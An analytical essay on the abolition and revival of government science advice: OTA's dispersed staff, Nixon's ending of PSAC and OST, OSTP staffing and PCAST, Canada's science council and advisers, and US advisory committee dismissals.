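| Vary Coates | Senior associate | Washington Academy of Sciences |
| Gerald Epstein | Senior analyst | A science and security policy center at the American Association for the Advancement of Science |
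| Todd LaPorte | Analyst | George Mason University |

All five people in the table stayed close to their old field, and at least four worked at some point for a university or a scientific society. That seems natural for people who knew science policy and had no inside route to a federal post. But the five are under 4% of the 130 professionals, and three are in the table because they were still interested enough in technology assessment to review a report about it. The table would list the same five people even if a third of OTA's analysts had left policy work for good, so it is no evidence that few did.

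Four of the five were senior analysts or higher. A 27-year-old research assistant with a bachelor's degree may have had a harder time, or an easier one because they had less to lose and could go to graduate school.

A good job ten years later also doesn't show how someone fared in between. Alic gave up a tenured university post in the late 1970s to join OTA and stayed until it closed. His biography goes straight from OTA's closure to his continuing work on technology and policy, as such biographies do, and leaves out whether he went without a salary for a time or could have returned to an equally secure post. Tenure is hard to get back after about 16 years away, so the closure could have left him much worse off even though his work continued.

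Some well-known former employees should be excluded from an assessment of how OTA's staff fared after it closed. Henry Kelly, who became president of the Federation of American Scientists, which works on science and security policy, is sometimes cited as an OTA success. His name is not on the 1995 staff list, so he had probably left before the final year. Gibbons had gone to the White House two years before the agency closed. Their careers suggest that OTA was a good place to have worked, but neither man lost his job when Congress abolished the agency.

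### The team that nobody reassembled

Congress lost OTA's staff as a working group, however well individual analysts did afterward. OTA put people from different disciplines on each project, alongside support staff who knew how to organize a workshop, get someone cleared to read classified material, or publish a long report. Some had covered the same subject for several Congresses. Once Blair was at Sigma Xi and Alic was writing on his own, a committee chair could no longer ask them to spend 18 months working on a question together.

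At least one former staff member, Coates, raised the possibility of a private successor soon after the closure, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* Such a body would have struggled to match OTA's standing, which came from a congressional board that no private group could appoint. xOTA kept people in contact, but it had no budget for new assessments and no committees to request them.

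Congress later hired other experts. At a hearing in the 116th Congress (2019 to early 2021), a member of the House Science Committee said the committee now had its own expert staff, many with PhDs. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes a proposal for an Office of the Congressional S&T Advisor, made up of scientifically literate staff for House and Senate committees. Either arrangement gives individual committees people to consult, but neither restores a single staff working for both chambers.

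Blair would now prefer to restart OTA under its old statute, with a permanent core staff, rotating specialists and a wider network of consultants around the country. Hardly any of his former colleagues could join, since an analyst who was 35 when OTA closed would be 66 in 2026.

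## White House science advice: abolished in 1973, restored by law in 1976, cut and rebuilt since

Three months after Congress created OTA in October 1972, President Nixon moved to abolish the White House science office. A committee of outside scientists that advised the president ended the same winter. Congress restored the office by statute in 1976, and every president since has kept it, though sometimes with little staff or influence. The committee's current successor, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), is established by executive order and has repeatedly lapsed and been revived.

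### From Sputnik to a White House office

President Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, inside an office that managed mobilization for the Korean War. The committee was obscure until 1954, when President Eisenhower met its members to discuss the danger of a surprise nuclear attack. The meeting led to a panel that proposed the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic satellites. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and appointed a full-time science adviser to chair it.

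PSAC's 18 members served staggered four-year terms and met two days a month. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, describe its main purpose as giving the president and the budget office a check on the sometimes self-serving proposals of federal agencies. Panels did much of the detailed work. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Richard Garwin (2012), an IBM physicist who served two terms on the committee, recalls about a dozen panels at any time, each with 10 to 15 members, on subjects from military aircraft to pesticides.

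By 1962 the science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, needed more staff, and only Congress could fund them. President Kennedy therefore used a reorganization plan to create the Office of Science and Technology (OST), with Wiesner as its director. The new office had a firmer legal basis than PSAC, but it also had to answer to Congress. It stayed small, with a dozen or so scientists according to Primack and von Hippel, or about two dozen professionals according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973).

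PSAC's influence had already begun to decline. *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002), a memoir by the physicist who ran the National Science Foundation in the 1970s, traces the decline to Kennedy's decision to enlarge the National Security Council staff, which gave presidents another source of military advice close at hand. The scientists took on pollution, food and other subjects on which the evidence was less clear and the politics harder. In a 1969 letter, Garwin complained that Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser, had not known that PSAC existed. Three of its panels were studying the war at the time, and the committee met in the building where Cooper worked.

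### Missile defense and the supersonic transport

Each year the Army had a missile-defense system ready to deploy, and a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) told the president in a Top Secret memo how an enemy could defeat it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote "We must get PSAC out of strategy" on one staff memo.

The argument became public in 1969, when Nixon asked Congress to fund a missile defense system called Safeguard. PSAC members asked the science adviser, Lee DuBridge, whether they should resign before testifying about it. According to Garwin, DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress needed their personal views. At the hearings, several former PSAC members and science advisers criticized the plan. One senator said he could not find any former science adviser who favored deployment.

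The second quarrel was over the supersonic transport, an airliner the government was helping to develop. Garwin chaired a review of the project for Nixon in 1969, and the White House kept the report secret. In an April 1970 letter, DuBridge said it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel's *Advising or Legitimizing?* concludes that DuBridge meant to mislead Representative Henry Reuss, who was trying to find out what was in the report.

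A separate review committee included the science adviser, and one of its panels found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the sonic boom intolerable. The White House released the committee's report eight months after it was completed, under pressure from Reuss. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) compare the report with the testimony of the project's director, William Magruder, who told Congress that the government's scientific authorities saw no evidence of likely significant harm.

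Garwin also testified against the aircraft, using only public sources. He compared himself to a lawyer who may serve several clients as long as he does not use one client's confidences in his work for another. Congress ended the project's funding in 1971.

Nixon had some reason to resent advisers who helped defeat his programs, even if he had told them not to resign. But his officials were citing the authority of scientists whose reports they would not release, and von Hippel and Primack found similar misrepresentation in virtually all the cases they studied. If the advisers had stayed silent, Congress would therefore have been left with a false account of the evidence.

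Relations were less hostile on chemical and biological warfare, where Kissinger asked for a PSAC panel. Nixon then renounced offensive biological weapons, going further than the panel expected, and extended the ban to toxins after the panel asked about them. Garwin admits that the panel's work played only a small part in the decision.

### How Nixon ended the committee and the office

Nixon needed only his power over appointments to end PSAC. He accepted the members' pro forma resignations and named no replacements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). The members learned of the decision in the fall of 1972, at a meeting called to discuss how to improve relations with the president. Stever arrived late and heard from the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was leaving, that the committee had been fired.

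Abolishing OST required a reorganization plan because one had created it. Nixon sent the plan to Congress on January 26, 1973, and it took effect on July 1 after Congress raised no objection during the 60-day review period. Stever was astonished that Congress accepted it with so little comment. One congressman told him that the president could presumably organize the White House as he liked.

The plan gave the office's legal functions to the director of the National Science Foundation, which had held many of them until Kennedy moved them in 1962. The White House budget office took over the science office's work on research budgets, and the National Security Council and the Defense Department took over its military work. Stever became science adviser while continuing to run the foundation. The administration first planned for him to report to Nixon through the Treasury secretary, George Shultz,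 but promised him direct access after scientists objected.

A former PSAC member told Physics Today that the new arrangement might work better than the old one if Stever and Shultz got on, since Shultz had real power over civilian research. Others doubted that one person could do both of Stever's jobs well.

The plan allowed OST's employees to move with their work, an option OTA's staff would lack in 1995. William Baker, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and chairman of a volunteer council of scientists and engineers supporting Nixon, told reporters that experienced people would go to the foundation. Stever tried to recruit several OST employees, with little success. Many were bitter, and others thought leaving the White House for the foundation was a step down.

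Nixon's official reasons, given in the message printed with the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), were that he wanted a smaller Executive Office (the group of staff offices around the president) and that the agencies could now manage their own science. The plan partly fits that account, because it also abolished a space council and an emergency-preparedness office, neither of which had embarrassed him over missile defense. He claimed closing the science office and the space council would save more than $2 million a year.

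The public dissent seems the best explanation for Nixon's refusal to replace PSAC. Saving money does not explain it, since a part-time committee cannot have cost much. When Stever said the White House still needed something like PSAC, Shultz and the budget director told him that this was "not in the cards". Nixon also said in his message that he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology, although PSAC had spent years criticizing that department's missile defenses. Stever thinks it simplistic to blame the quarrel over missile defense alone, and Garwin says only that it probably contributed. PSAC's long loss of influence helps explain why so few people in the White House defended it.

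### The 1976 act and its limits

Soon after he took over from Nixon in August 1974, President Ford wanted to bring back a science office, but it took almost two years. White House domestic policy staff left over from Nixon's time caused some of the delay because they did not want to give up control. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller finally carried the decision memo into the Oval Office himself and brought it out signed.

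Ford could have acted by executive order, but he chose legislation, which meant bargaining with Congress over how strong the office should be. The Senate first passed a bill by Edward Kennedy for a three-person council. The House preferred Ford's plan for an office under one director, but required Senate confirmation of the director. Kennedy then proposed to let the director set funding levels for federal science and to require the president to explain any disagreement. The administration objected that this would usurp the president's role, and Kennedy gave way. Ford signed the compromise on May 11, 1976.

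The 1976 act established the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the Executive Office and repealed the part of Nixon's plan that had transferred the old office's functions to the National Science Foundation. It provides for a Senate-confirmed director, whose duties include advising the president and helping with research budgets. It allows up to four associate directors but does not require any.

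The act sets no minimum staff or budget and no deadline for nominating a director. Congress also cannot make the president appoint the director as an Assistant to the President, the rank that usually brings better access. OSTP helps write an annual memo on research priorities and comments on agencies' budget requests, but the president and the budget director decide. A president may also appoint other science advisers and listen to them instead.

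The 1976 act did not secure every body it created. It set up an outside advisory committee, which President Carter abolished less than two years later. The legal note *Abolition of President's Committee on Science and Technology; Transfer of Functions* records that Carter's reorganization plan took effect for the committee in February 1978 and passed its functions to the president. Two coordinating bodies from the same act also lost their statutory status, and Carter re-created them by executive order. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan No. I of 1977*, Carter (1977) promised to eliminate seven of the 17 units in the Executive Office. OSTP survived, although *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1977* (1977) transferred some of its functions. A president could not make these changes by reorganization plan today, because the authority for such plans has lapsed.

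### Staff, rank and money since 1977

OSTP's official staff count can understate the number of people working there by a factor of four. The count, in full-time equivalents (FTE), covers only people the office itself pays. Many others are detailees (civil servants on loan from other agencies), fellows often paid by scientific societies or foundations, or people on temporary assignment from universities and state governments. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a later Congressional Research Service report, found 136 names on the office's staff list for October 2022, when the official count was about 33. OSTP also draws on a separate research institute of about 40 people, which Congress funds through the National Science Foundation.

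The staff and money figures in the table come from the two Congressional Research Service reports. A dash means the reports give no figure. Waiting times are approximate and are counted from inauguration day.

| President | Staff | Wait for a confirmed director | Director's rank | Cuts and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | – | 4 months | Adviser | Lost its statutory outside committee in 1978 |
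| Reagan | – | 6 months | Adviser | Lowest funding after inflation, in fiscal 1989 |
| G. H. W. Bush | – | 6 months | Assistant to the President | Highest funding after inflation, in fiscal 1993 |
| Clinton | Peak of 36 FTE; later about 60 detailees and fellows as well | About a week | Assistant to the President | No more than 33 FTE from fiscal 1996 |
| G. W. Bush | 20–33 FTE, plus 30–40 detailees | 9 months | Adviser | Two associate directors, down from four |
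| Obama | 20–33 FTE, plus about 30 loaned staff and fellows, rising to 70 | 2 months | Assistant to the President | Congress cut funding by 32% in fiscal 2012 |
| Trump, first term | 19 FTE in 2018; 71 people in all by February 2020 | Over 23 months | Adviser | Lowest official staffing since at least 1993 |
| Biden | About 33 FTE in 2022; 136 names on the staff list | 4 months, then a 7-month gap in 2022 | Assistant to the President and Cabinet member | Funding up 20% in fiscal 2023 |
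| Trump, second term | – | 2 months | Assistant to the President | – |

The 2012 cut looks larger than it was because the Energy Department took over the cost of PCAST that year. But after inflation, OSTP's funding in 2021 was about half its 1993 level.

The official figures also understate how far staffing at OSTP fell in 2017 and 2018. They show a drop to 19 FTE, just below the range of 20 to 33 over the previous two decades, but they had never included people on loan or on fellowships, who made up about two-thirds of the office at the end of the Obama administration. Political appointees leave with their president, and loaned staff eventually return to their agencies. A new president who does not replace them can therefore lose most of the office within months, without dismissing anyone or asking Congress for a cut.

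The same arrangement made recovery quick. By February 2020, a year after the Senate confirmed the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier as director, OSTP had 71 people. Of these, 25 were its own political and career staff, and 43 were detailees, fellows or people on temporary assignment. The staff list had nearly doubled by October 2022, although the office's own payroll had grown much less. Some experts want more career staff, who would stay from one president to the next and remember how the office works.

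Giving the science adviser a high rank does not guarantee that the leadership posts below are filled, either. President Biden was the first president to put the science adviser in the Cabinet, but in February 2023 every associate director's post was vacant, and deputies who did not need Senate confirmation ran the policy teams.

The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios as director in March 2025, 21 months earlier in President Trump's second term than it had confirmed a director in his first. Blevins's staffing figures end in 2023, so they don't show whether the office has since grown or shrunk. Its dependence on borrowed staff is a concern because the agencies that lend them have been losing employees.

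OSTP's statute also does not give it control over new subjects. In the fall of 2026, Trump set up a separate Super Intelligence Force for AI.

### PCAST, renewed by order

After Carter abolished the statutory committee, the White House had no comparable outside panel until 1982, when President Reagan's science adviser created a White House Science Council. The council reported to the adviser, not the president, and many scientists thought it weak. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* describes a meeting at which Lewis Branscomb of Harvard called for an updated PSAC. President George H. W. Bush created PCAST by executive order in 1990.

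Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each issued a new order for a slightly different council. It was most active under Obama, when it met six times a year and published 36 reports, compared with three or four meetings a year and 18 reports under George W. Bush. These figures come partly from Obama's own OSTP, and the number of reports is weak evidence of whether anyone used them.

Trump then appointed no members to PCAST until October 22, 2019, 33 months into his first term, when he issued a new order and named seven people. The Energy Department's spending on the council fell from $751,000 in fiscal 2015 to $48,000 in both 2018 and 2019, then rose to an estimated $812,000 in 2020. The council had published nothing under Trump by March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

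Presidents had assigned PCAST the duties of two panels that Congress required, on computing and nanotechnology, but this did not make Trump fill its seats. OSTP kept a small paid staff through the same period. This suggests that the 1976 act helped, though the comparison covers only two bodies, and a permanent office is harder to leave empty than a part-time council.

Biden re-established PCAST in January 2021, and Trump ordered a new version in January 2025, within days of returning to office. That same year, federal agencies closed an unusual number of their own advisory committees. A president who generally distrusts outside advice may still want a council he chooses himself.

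PCAST's first known role in the recent debate over AI safety came in November 2026, when the White House said Trump had commissioned it to write a report on AI's risks. The same statement, cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), promised continued American leadership in AI.

The council's closeness to the president could help or hurt that report. A White House official normally chairs or co-chairs PCAST, which may make its recommendations easier to adopt but puts the official in an awkward position if members disagree with policy. Members have more protection against secrecy than Garwin had in 1969, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act's openness rules now cover the council, but they have no more protection against dismissal.

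## Canada: a science council closed, a national science advisor abolished, a new advisor appointed

The Canadian government closed the Science Council of Canada in 1992, even though the council had its own act of Parliament. A later government abolished the post of National Science Advisor in 2008, and Canada did not appoint a Chief Science Advisor until nine years later. The new post still has no statute, though the council's closure suggests that a statute would not guarantee its survival. The United States acted faster, with Congress writing the White House science office into law in 1976, three years after President Nixon abolished its predecessor.

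### The Science Council and the 1992 budget

Parliament created the Science Council in 1966. Its members came from universities and companies, and the council's authority came from how broadly they represented Canadian science, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Science Council of Canada*. Its reports gave the members' consensus and usually recommended action, which OTA deliberately avoided doing. The council also tried to warn governments early about new problems.

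As the council lost direct access to political leaders, it took its ideas to the public. Roger Voyer, writing in the science-policy newsletter Research Money, credits it with starting successful public debates but doubts that it had much effect on policy. One of the main ideas it promoted was "technological sovereignty", which held that the state should help build Canadian technology to make the country less dependent on foreign companies. Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservative government, elected in 1984, wanted markets to play a larger part. By 1992 the government had already set up other advisory bodies, which focused on the commercial uses of research.

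The budget of February 25, 1992, included a plan to "eliminate, consolidate, defer or privatize" 46 public bodies to streamline government. The Science Council and the Economic Council of Canada were among those to be eliminated. Dufour and Kinder, in *Canada requires a new, effective and inclusive science advisory architecture*, put the total savings at $22 million (Canadian, like all the sums below).

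Voyer thinks the government closed bodies that might embarrass it. The small savings fit that view, but neither Voyer nor Dufour and Kinder identify a report that provoked the decision. A simpler explanation is that the government had disagreed with the council's main idea for years and now had advisers it preferred.

The council's statute did not delay its closure. The council closed in June 1992, four months after the budget and before Parliament had passed the act dissolving it. Mulroney had a majority and could count on winning the vote. The act passed the following year, which probably explains why The Canadian Encyclopedia dates the closure to 1993.

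The council's published reports survive, but histories of the council concentrate on its ideas, so it is hard to say where its staff went or which studies they left unfinished. Voyer says that Industry Canada, the federal industry department, filled the gap in policy advice and wrote several science and technology strategies. Advice that had come from an independent council now came largely from civil servants who worked for a minister.

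### Arthur Carty's four years

In December 2003 the new Liberal prime minister, Paul Martin, chose the chemist Arthur Carty as National Science Advisor. Carty had run the National Research Council, the government's main research organization, for about ten years. He started on April 1, 2004. The post had no basis in statute and no job description.

Carty also had almost no staff. The journalist Peter Calamai wrote that he received "a smidgen of money" and had to borrow professionals from other public bodies. By September 2004, a partnership of science and engineering groups had made proper funding for the office its first request for the next federal budget. Carty remained the only permanent employee until an executive assistant joined him in 2006. By his count, his British counterpart had a staff of 120 and his American counterpart 60.

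On March 6, 2008, Carty described the office's decline to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology. Martin used to phone him, sometimes on weekends, and once asked him from a G8 summit about an article criticizing Genome Canada, a research funder. But the office was already weak under Martin, the prime minister who created it, because Carty had no regular access to him or the cabinet. Carty admitted that this had frustrated him.

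Carty's office as national science advisor became weaker after Stephen Harper's Conservatives took power in early 2006. In mid-2006 the government moved the office from the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, to Industry Canada. A letter from the industry minister limited its work to three areas. Harper never asked for Carty's advice, and the government did not invite his office to its national consultations on the new science and technology strategy it published in May 2007. In October 2007 Carty learned that the office would close, and it closed on March 31, 2008.

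The government said publicly that Carty had chosen to retire, but he told the committee that he announced his retirement only after learning of the closure. This contradicted the industry minister, Jim Prentice, as Research Money pointed out in *Arthur Carty critical of government decision to eliminate national science advisor position*.

### A council in place of an adviser

At the same hearing, Conservative MPs argued that a new Science, Technology and Innovation Council would do the job better. The government had combined Carty's office and two older advisory panels into the council. It had 18 members and was led by the chemist Howard Alper. Its written mandate was to advise on policy and publish regular comparisons of Canadian science with that of other countries. The committee's chair, also a Conservative, said Alper was in essence the national science advisor.

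The MPs were right about the old office's defects. One quoted a Research Money article that blamed a tiny budget, a vague mandate and no reporting route to cabinet. Carty conceded much of this and called the new council's members eminent. But he objected that a part-time council, studying subjects the government chose for it, could not answer a prime minister who needed advice that day. Three of the council's members were deputy ministers, the civil servants who run departments, and it reported to the industry minister rather than to the public. Carty wanted both a council and an adviser, and said the United States, Britain and Japan had both.

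Carty had the better argument. The defects his critics listed were reasons to give the office more staff and a clearer mandate, and the government had worsened some of them by moving the office and narrowing its work. Saving money was also a weak reason to abolish it, since the office had spent about $815,000 in its last full year.

Conservative members spent much of the hearing on Carty's expenses. They objected to about $100,000 a year in travel and hospitality, an 87-cent cup of coffee, and a $3,000 opera evening that dated from before he became adviser. Travel and hospitality took up about 13% of the budget, so it was fair to ask about them, but his official mandate included representing Canadian science abroad. Scott Brison, a Liberal member, apologized to him on the committee's behalf. Few public servants would want to end a career that way, and the hearing might have discouraged candidates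 for similar jobs.

### What survived Carty's office

The staff on loan had employers to return to, so the closure was easier on them than OTA's closure had been on its analysts. Carty left the public service. Paul Dufour, the office's interim executive director, later joined a science-policy institute at the University of Ottawa. In 2016 the two published *Reflections on science advisory systems* with Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, and another co-author. They were the office's two most senior people, so their careers are a poor guide to what happened to anyone else.

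Carty promised the committee copies of the office's studies on nanotechnology and major science investments. He described no plan for transferring the office's files or contacts to Alper's council.

The office's most lasting achievement was the Council of Canadian Academies, which assembles expert panels to assess the evidence on public questions. It came about because Carty pressed the Martin government to fund a Canadian equivalent of the US National Academy of Sciences. The council received $30 million and had its own board, so closing Carty's office did not affect it. Its newsletter, *The Advance* (2026), shows that it was still active in November 2026, running a series of online conversations about AI.

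Carty's plan for large research facilities did less well. His office had led a national consultation on how the government should choose, fund and oversee projects such as particle accelerators, and in 2008 he called the resulting framework "still critical". In 2022 the Government of Canada acknowledged in a reply to a parliamentary committee that there was "little coordination" in how it managed or funded these facilities over their lifetimes. By then it was drawing on a new adviser's work. Ministers might have ignored the framework even if Carty had stayed, but after 2008 there was no adviser to keep raising it.

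### Nine years without an adviser

Canada still had science advice between 2008 and 2017. Departments had their own scientists, and Alper's council published several comparisons of Canada's research performance. But the government lacked a full-time adviser who could quickly bring together experts from different departments and universities. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Canada had a chief public health officer but no national science adviser. Nobody can say whether an adviser would have changed any decision that year.

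Critics often said the Harper government had "muzzled" its own scientists, chiefly by controlling when they could speak to journalists. In December 2013 Kennedy Stewart, an opposition MP, introduced a bill to create a parliamentary science officer. He told the House, according to the debate record republished on openparliament.ca (2013), that policymakers often ignored evidence and that federal scientists were "unduly prevented" from sharing their research. The government's defenders replied that federal scientists still published widely and gave interviews, and that ministers were the proper spokespeople for their departments. That does not fully answer the complaint, because a scientist who is free to publish a paper may still need permission to explain it to a reporter.

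The argument continued for years. At a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research in June 2026, a Liberal MP asked how long federal scientists had taken to recover from the muzzling. The Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, said she could not give a figure. A Conservative objected that Nemer had not been in office at the time.

An adviser might not have prevented the muzzling. Carty's post does not seem to have included a duty to protect scientists' freedom to speak, and an adviser the prime minister never consulted would have had little influence over the rules.

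Science for Peace, a Canadian group critical of the Harper government, lists other bodies and programs that it says the government abolished. One was the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, which advised on how to reconcile economic growth with environmental protection. The government repealed the Round Table's 1993 statute through its 2012 budget bill, and the Round Table closed in 2013. The foreign minister, John Baird, was unusually open in linking the closure to the body's conclusions, telling the House that taxpayers should not have to pay for reports promoting a carbon tax.

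A statute might have helped protect Carty's office, although it did not save the Round Table. Harper had a majority in 2012 and could be sure of repealing the Round Table's act. In 2008 he had no majority, and members of all three opposition parties criticized the closure of Carty's office, so they might have voted down a repeal. The government could still have cut the office's funding or left the post vacant.

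### A new office under an old idea

The Liberals promised a new adviser before they returned to power in 2015. That May, one of their MPs told the House that the planned chief science officer was "related to" the adviser position the Conservatives had removed, according to openparliament.ca. The new officer would also be responsible for ensuring that federal scientists could speak freely. In September 2017, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau appointed Nemer, a medical researcher and vice-president of the University of Ottawa, as Chief Science Advisor.

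The Office of the Chief Science Advisor lists that responsibility first among its functions. Nemer also advises on how the government should consider scientific analysis in its decisions and on how to improve the advisory system. She delivers an annual report to the prime minister and the science minister.

The government revived the idea of a science advisor but had to build a new office, although the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research wrote in 2022 that it had "restored" the position. After nine years there was no team to reassemble, and the new post had a different title and a wider mandate. Nemer told the committee in 2024 that when she arrived "there was space. There was no one in it." The government lent her two people to help set up, according to the openparliament.ca transcript. Carty had warned in 2008 that Canada kept dismantling its advisory bodies and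 then starting again, having learned few lessons.

Nemer's reported budget was $2 million in 2017, about twice what Carty's office had expected to spend in its final year, and she put it at $3 million to $3.5 million in 2024. Her office was still so small that it fell behind on its annual reports. When the health minister wanted a study of long COVID, Nemer had to pay for it from her existing budget.

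With these resources, Nemer helped the government's management board and the union that represents federal scientists write a model policy on scientific integrity. Twenty-two departments and agencies had adopted such a policy by 2022. The union's involvement suggests that the complaints about muzzling were more than a campaign theme. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nemer assembled a dozen expert panels and task forces and helped launch a national research network. Carty had said a part-time council could not provide this kind of quick, wide consultation. The government's 2022 reply praised the work highly, but that praise is not independent evidence that the advice changed decisions.

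### Still no statute

Like the old post, the new one is legally weak because no act of Parliament requires it to exist. The prime minister appoints the adviser for a fixed term. The 2022 committee report recommended putting the adviser's mandate into law, as Quebec had done for its chief scientist. The government answered that it would "continue to study" the idea. In June 2026, Nemer reminded the committee of its recommendation.

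Other proposals would have made an adviser answer to Parliament. Stewart's 2013 bill would have created an officer of Parliament, whom a prime minister could not simply remove, but it completed only its first reading, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-558* (2013). He introduced another version in 2016 and argued that the old national science advisor had advised only the prime minister, as the debate in openparliament.ca's *Parliamentary Science Officer Act* (2016) records. That bill did not become law either. In 2021 the House created a permanent committee on science and research instead. In *House of Commons votes for creation of a Standing Committee on Science*, the Canadian Science Policy Centre welcomed the committee partly because advisory posts "can easily disappear", as Carty's had. The committee lets an adviser speak to MPs in public, but it cannot prevent the post from being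 abolished.

Nemer was still in office in September 2026. As of that June, she had not met Prime Minister Mark Carney since the April 2025 election, though she expected to within weeks. The government had not consulted her about cuts to research across its departments. It also had not consulted her before the agriculture department decided in January 2026 to close seven research sites, according to openparliament.ca. She told MPs that nobody was obliged to consult her.

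Her position resembles Carty's in 2007 but is stronger in some respects. She met regularly with the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, who had just asked her for advice on turning Canadian research into products. The minister responsible for AI had also consulted her about the national AI strategy, whereas Carty's office had struggled to get any part in the strategy of its time.

Canada now has a science adviser but lacks the kind of council that the Harper government offered as a substitute for an adviser. A new council was planned in 2019, but three years later witnesses could not identify anything that had come of the plan. In March 2026, Nemer asked in *Study on Governance and Accountability of Federal Science Policy and Institutions* for an independent council to work alongside her office, much as Carty had in 2008. After Nemer's last reappointment, Lowey reported in *Increasing the place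 of science within government* that her term runs until September 2027. A prime minister could end the post then by not appointing a successor.

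## Mass dismissals from US federal scientific advisory committees

The US government takes advice from tens of thousands of outside experts, whereas Arthur Carty and Mona Nemer each advised Canada's government from one small office. A US department head can dismiss nearly all of the department's advisers in a day. Administrations of both parties have removed advisers in groups since 2017, but the second Trump administration has gone much further by also ending many committees.

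The federal government had 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 264 of them in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and only three in the housing department. The median committee had 16 members in fiscal 2020, but a few are very large. In fiscal 2007, more than 65,000 people served on just over 900 committees, an average of about 70 per committee.

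Congress created more than 580 of these committees, and agencies cannot end many of them on their own. But Congress seldom decides who sits on them. Unless a law or presidential directive provides otherwise, the agency head chooses the members, whose terms often last only two years. An official who dislikes a committee's advice can therefore dismiss everyone, or wait for their terms to expire, and appoint people with other views. The committee keeps its name and legal duties. If no statute requires the committee, the official can end it. The main legal restraint on appointments is the requirement of a fair balance of viewpoints, and enforcing it usually takes a lawsuit.

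### The EPA's bar on its own grant holders

On October 31, 2017, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then led by Scott Pruitt, barred holders of its grants from serving on its advisory committees. The agency said it wanted its advisers to be independent, which was a reasonable concern, since scientists who depend on an agency for money may hesitate to criticize it. But the EPA had previously concluded that grant holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, and the new rule placed no similar restriction on scientists funded by the industries the agency regulates.

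The EPA in effect asked the affected members to choose between their seats and their research money, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates*. The share of academics on its science advisory committees fell from 77% in January 2017 to 55% in March 2018, according to figures from GAO, Congress's auditor, cited in Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. GAO found that the share had held steady at about 82% over the same months of President Obama's first term. The EPA also skipped ethics reviews for several new advisers, which makes its stated concern about conflicts of interest harder to believe. GAO found notable shifts in membership on only four of the 18 EPA committees it reviewed.

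Scientists and advocacy groups filed three lawsuits. Federal judges in Washington and Massachusetts ruled for the EPA, holding that courts had no power to review the rule, but appeals courts reversed both decisions. A judge in New York ruled against the agency in February 2020. The judge struck down the bar on April 15, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020).

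The appeals court in Washington ruled six days later. According to Justia's summary of *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the court held that federal regulations on advisory committees gave judges a standard to apply, and that the EPA had not rationally addressed its earlier view of grant holders. An agency could still adopt such a rule in future if it followed the right procedure and explained why it had changed its position.

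In June 2020 the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal the New York ruling. The scientists had won after about two and a half years, but the ruling did not give any of them their seats back. The EPA added that the decision did not affect its committees' current membership, a point the plaintiffs had accepted. The next month, environmental groups asked the agency to reinstate the members who had lost their seats. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Says It's Not Required to Review Science Panel Membership* (2020) reported that the agency refused a day later.

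### Seven members, without the other twenty

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a seven-member body that the act created, leads the outside review. Seven people cannot cover every relevant discipline in depth, so the EPA used to add a temporary panel for each pollutant. The panel on particulate matter (fine airborne particles such as soot) was formed in November 2015 and had 20 experts.

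Andrew Wheeler, the EPA's acting head, ended the panel on October 10, 2018. Christopher Frey, one of its members, told NC State University that the members learned of the decision from a press release, while E&E News' *EPA scraps science panel* reported that an EPA employee had emailed them. Wheeler also appointed five new members to the seven-member committee that day. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program found that the agency had replaced all seven by the end of the year.

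The Independent quoted the EPA as saying that leaving the review to the seven was consistent with the Clean Air Act and the committee's charter. The act required a committee of seven but let the administrator choose its members, and it did not require the larger panel. The EPA's legal justification did not explain why seven people would do the job better than 27. A vice president of the American Lung Association accused the agency of rushing the process to get the result it wanted. A year later, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) hosted the dismissed scientists when they met to review the evidence independently of the agency.

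### The order to end a third of discretionary committees

President Trump extended the cuts to the whole government with Executive Order 13875, signed on June 14, 2019. The order gave agencies until September 30 to end at least a third of the committees they had set up on their own authority, including any that had achieved their objectives. If the government still had more than 350 discretionary committees, an agency needed a waiver from the White House budget office to create another. Officials said that too many unaccountable committees were slowing down regulation. *Trump Order Requires Science Agencies to Cull Advisory Panels* (Thomas, 2019) points out that many science agencies use such committees to stay in touch with researchers.

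The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees* calculated from 2017 data that the order would require agencies to end at least 144 committees, leaving no more than 289. The starting total may have included grant-review panels and independent regulators' committees, which the order appeared to exempt.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many committees the order ended. The number in fiscal 2019 was probably well below 144, because Bloomberg Law described the roughly 160 terminations in fiscal 2025 as by far the most in nearly three decades of records. President Biden revoked the order on January 20, 2021, and the government had about as many committees in 2023 as in 2017.

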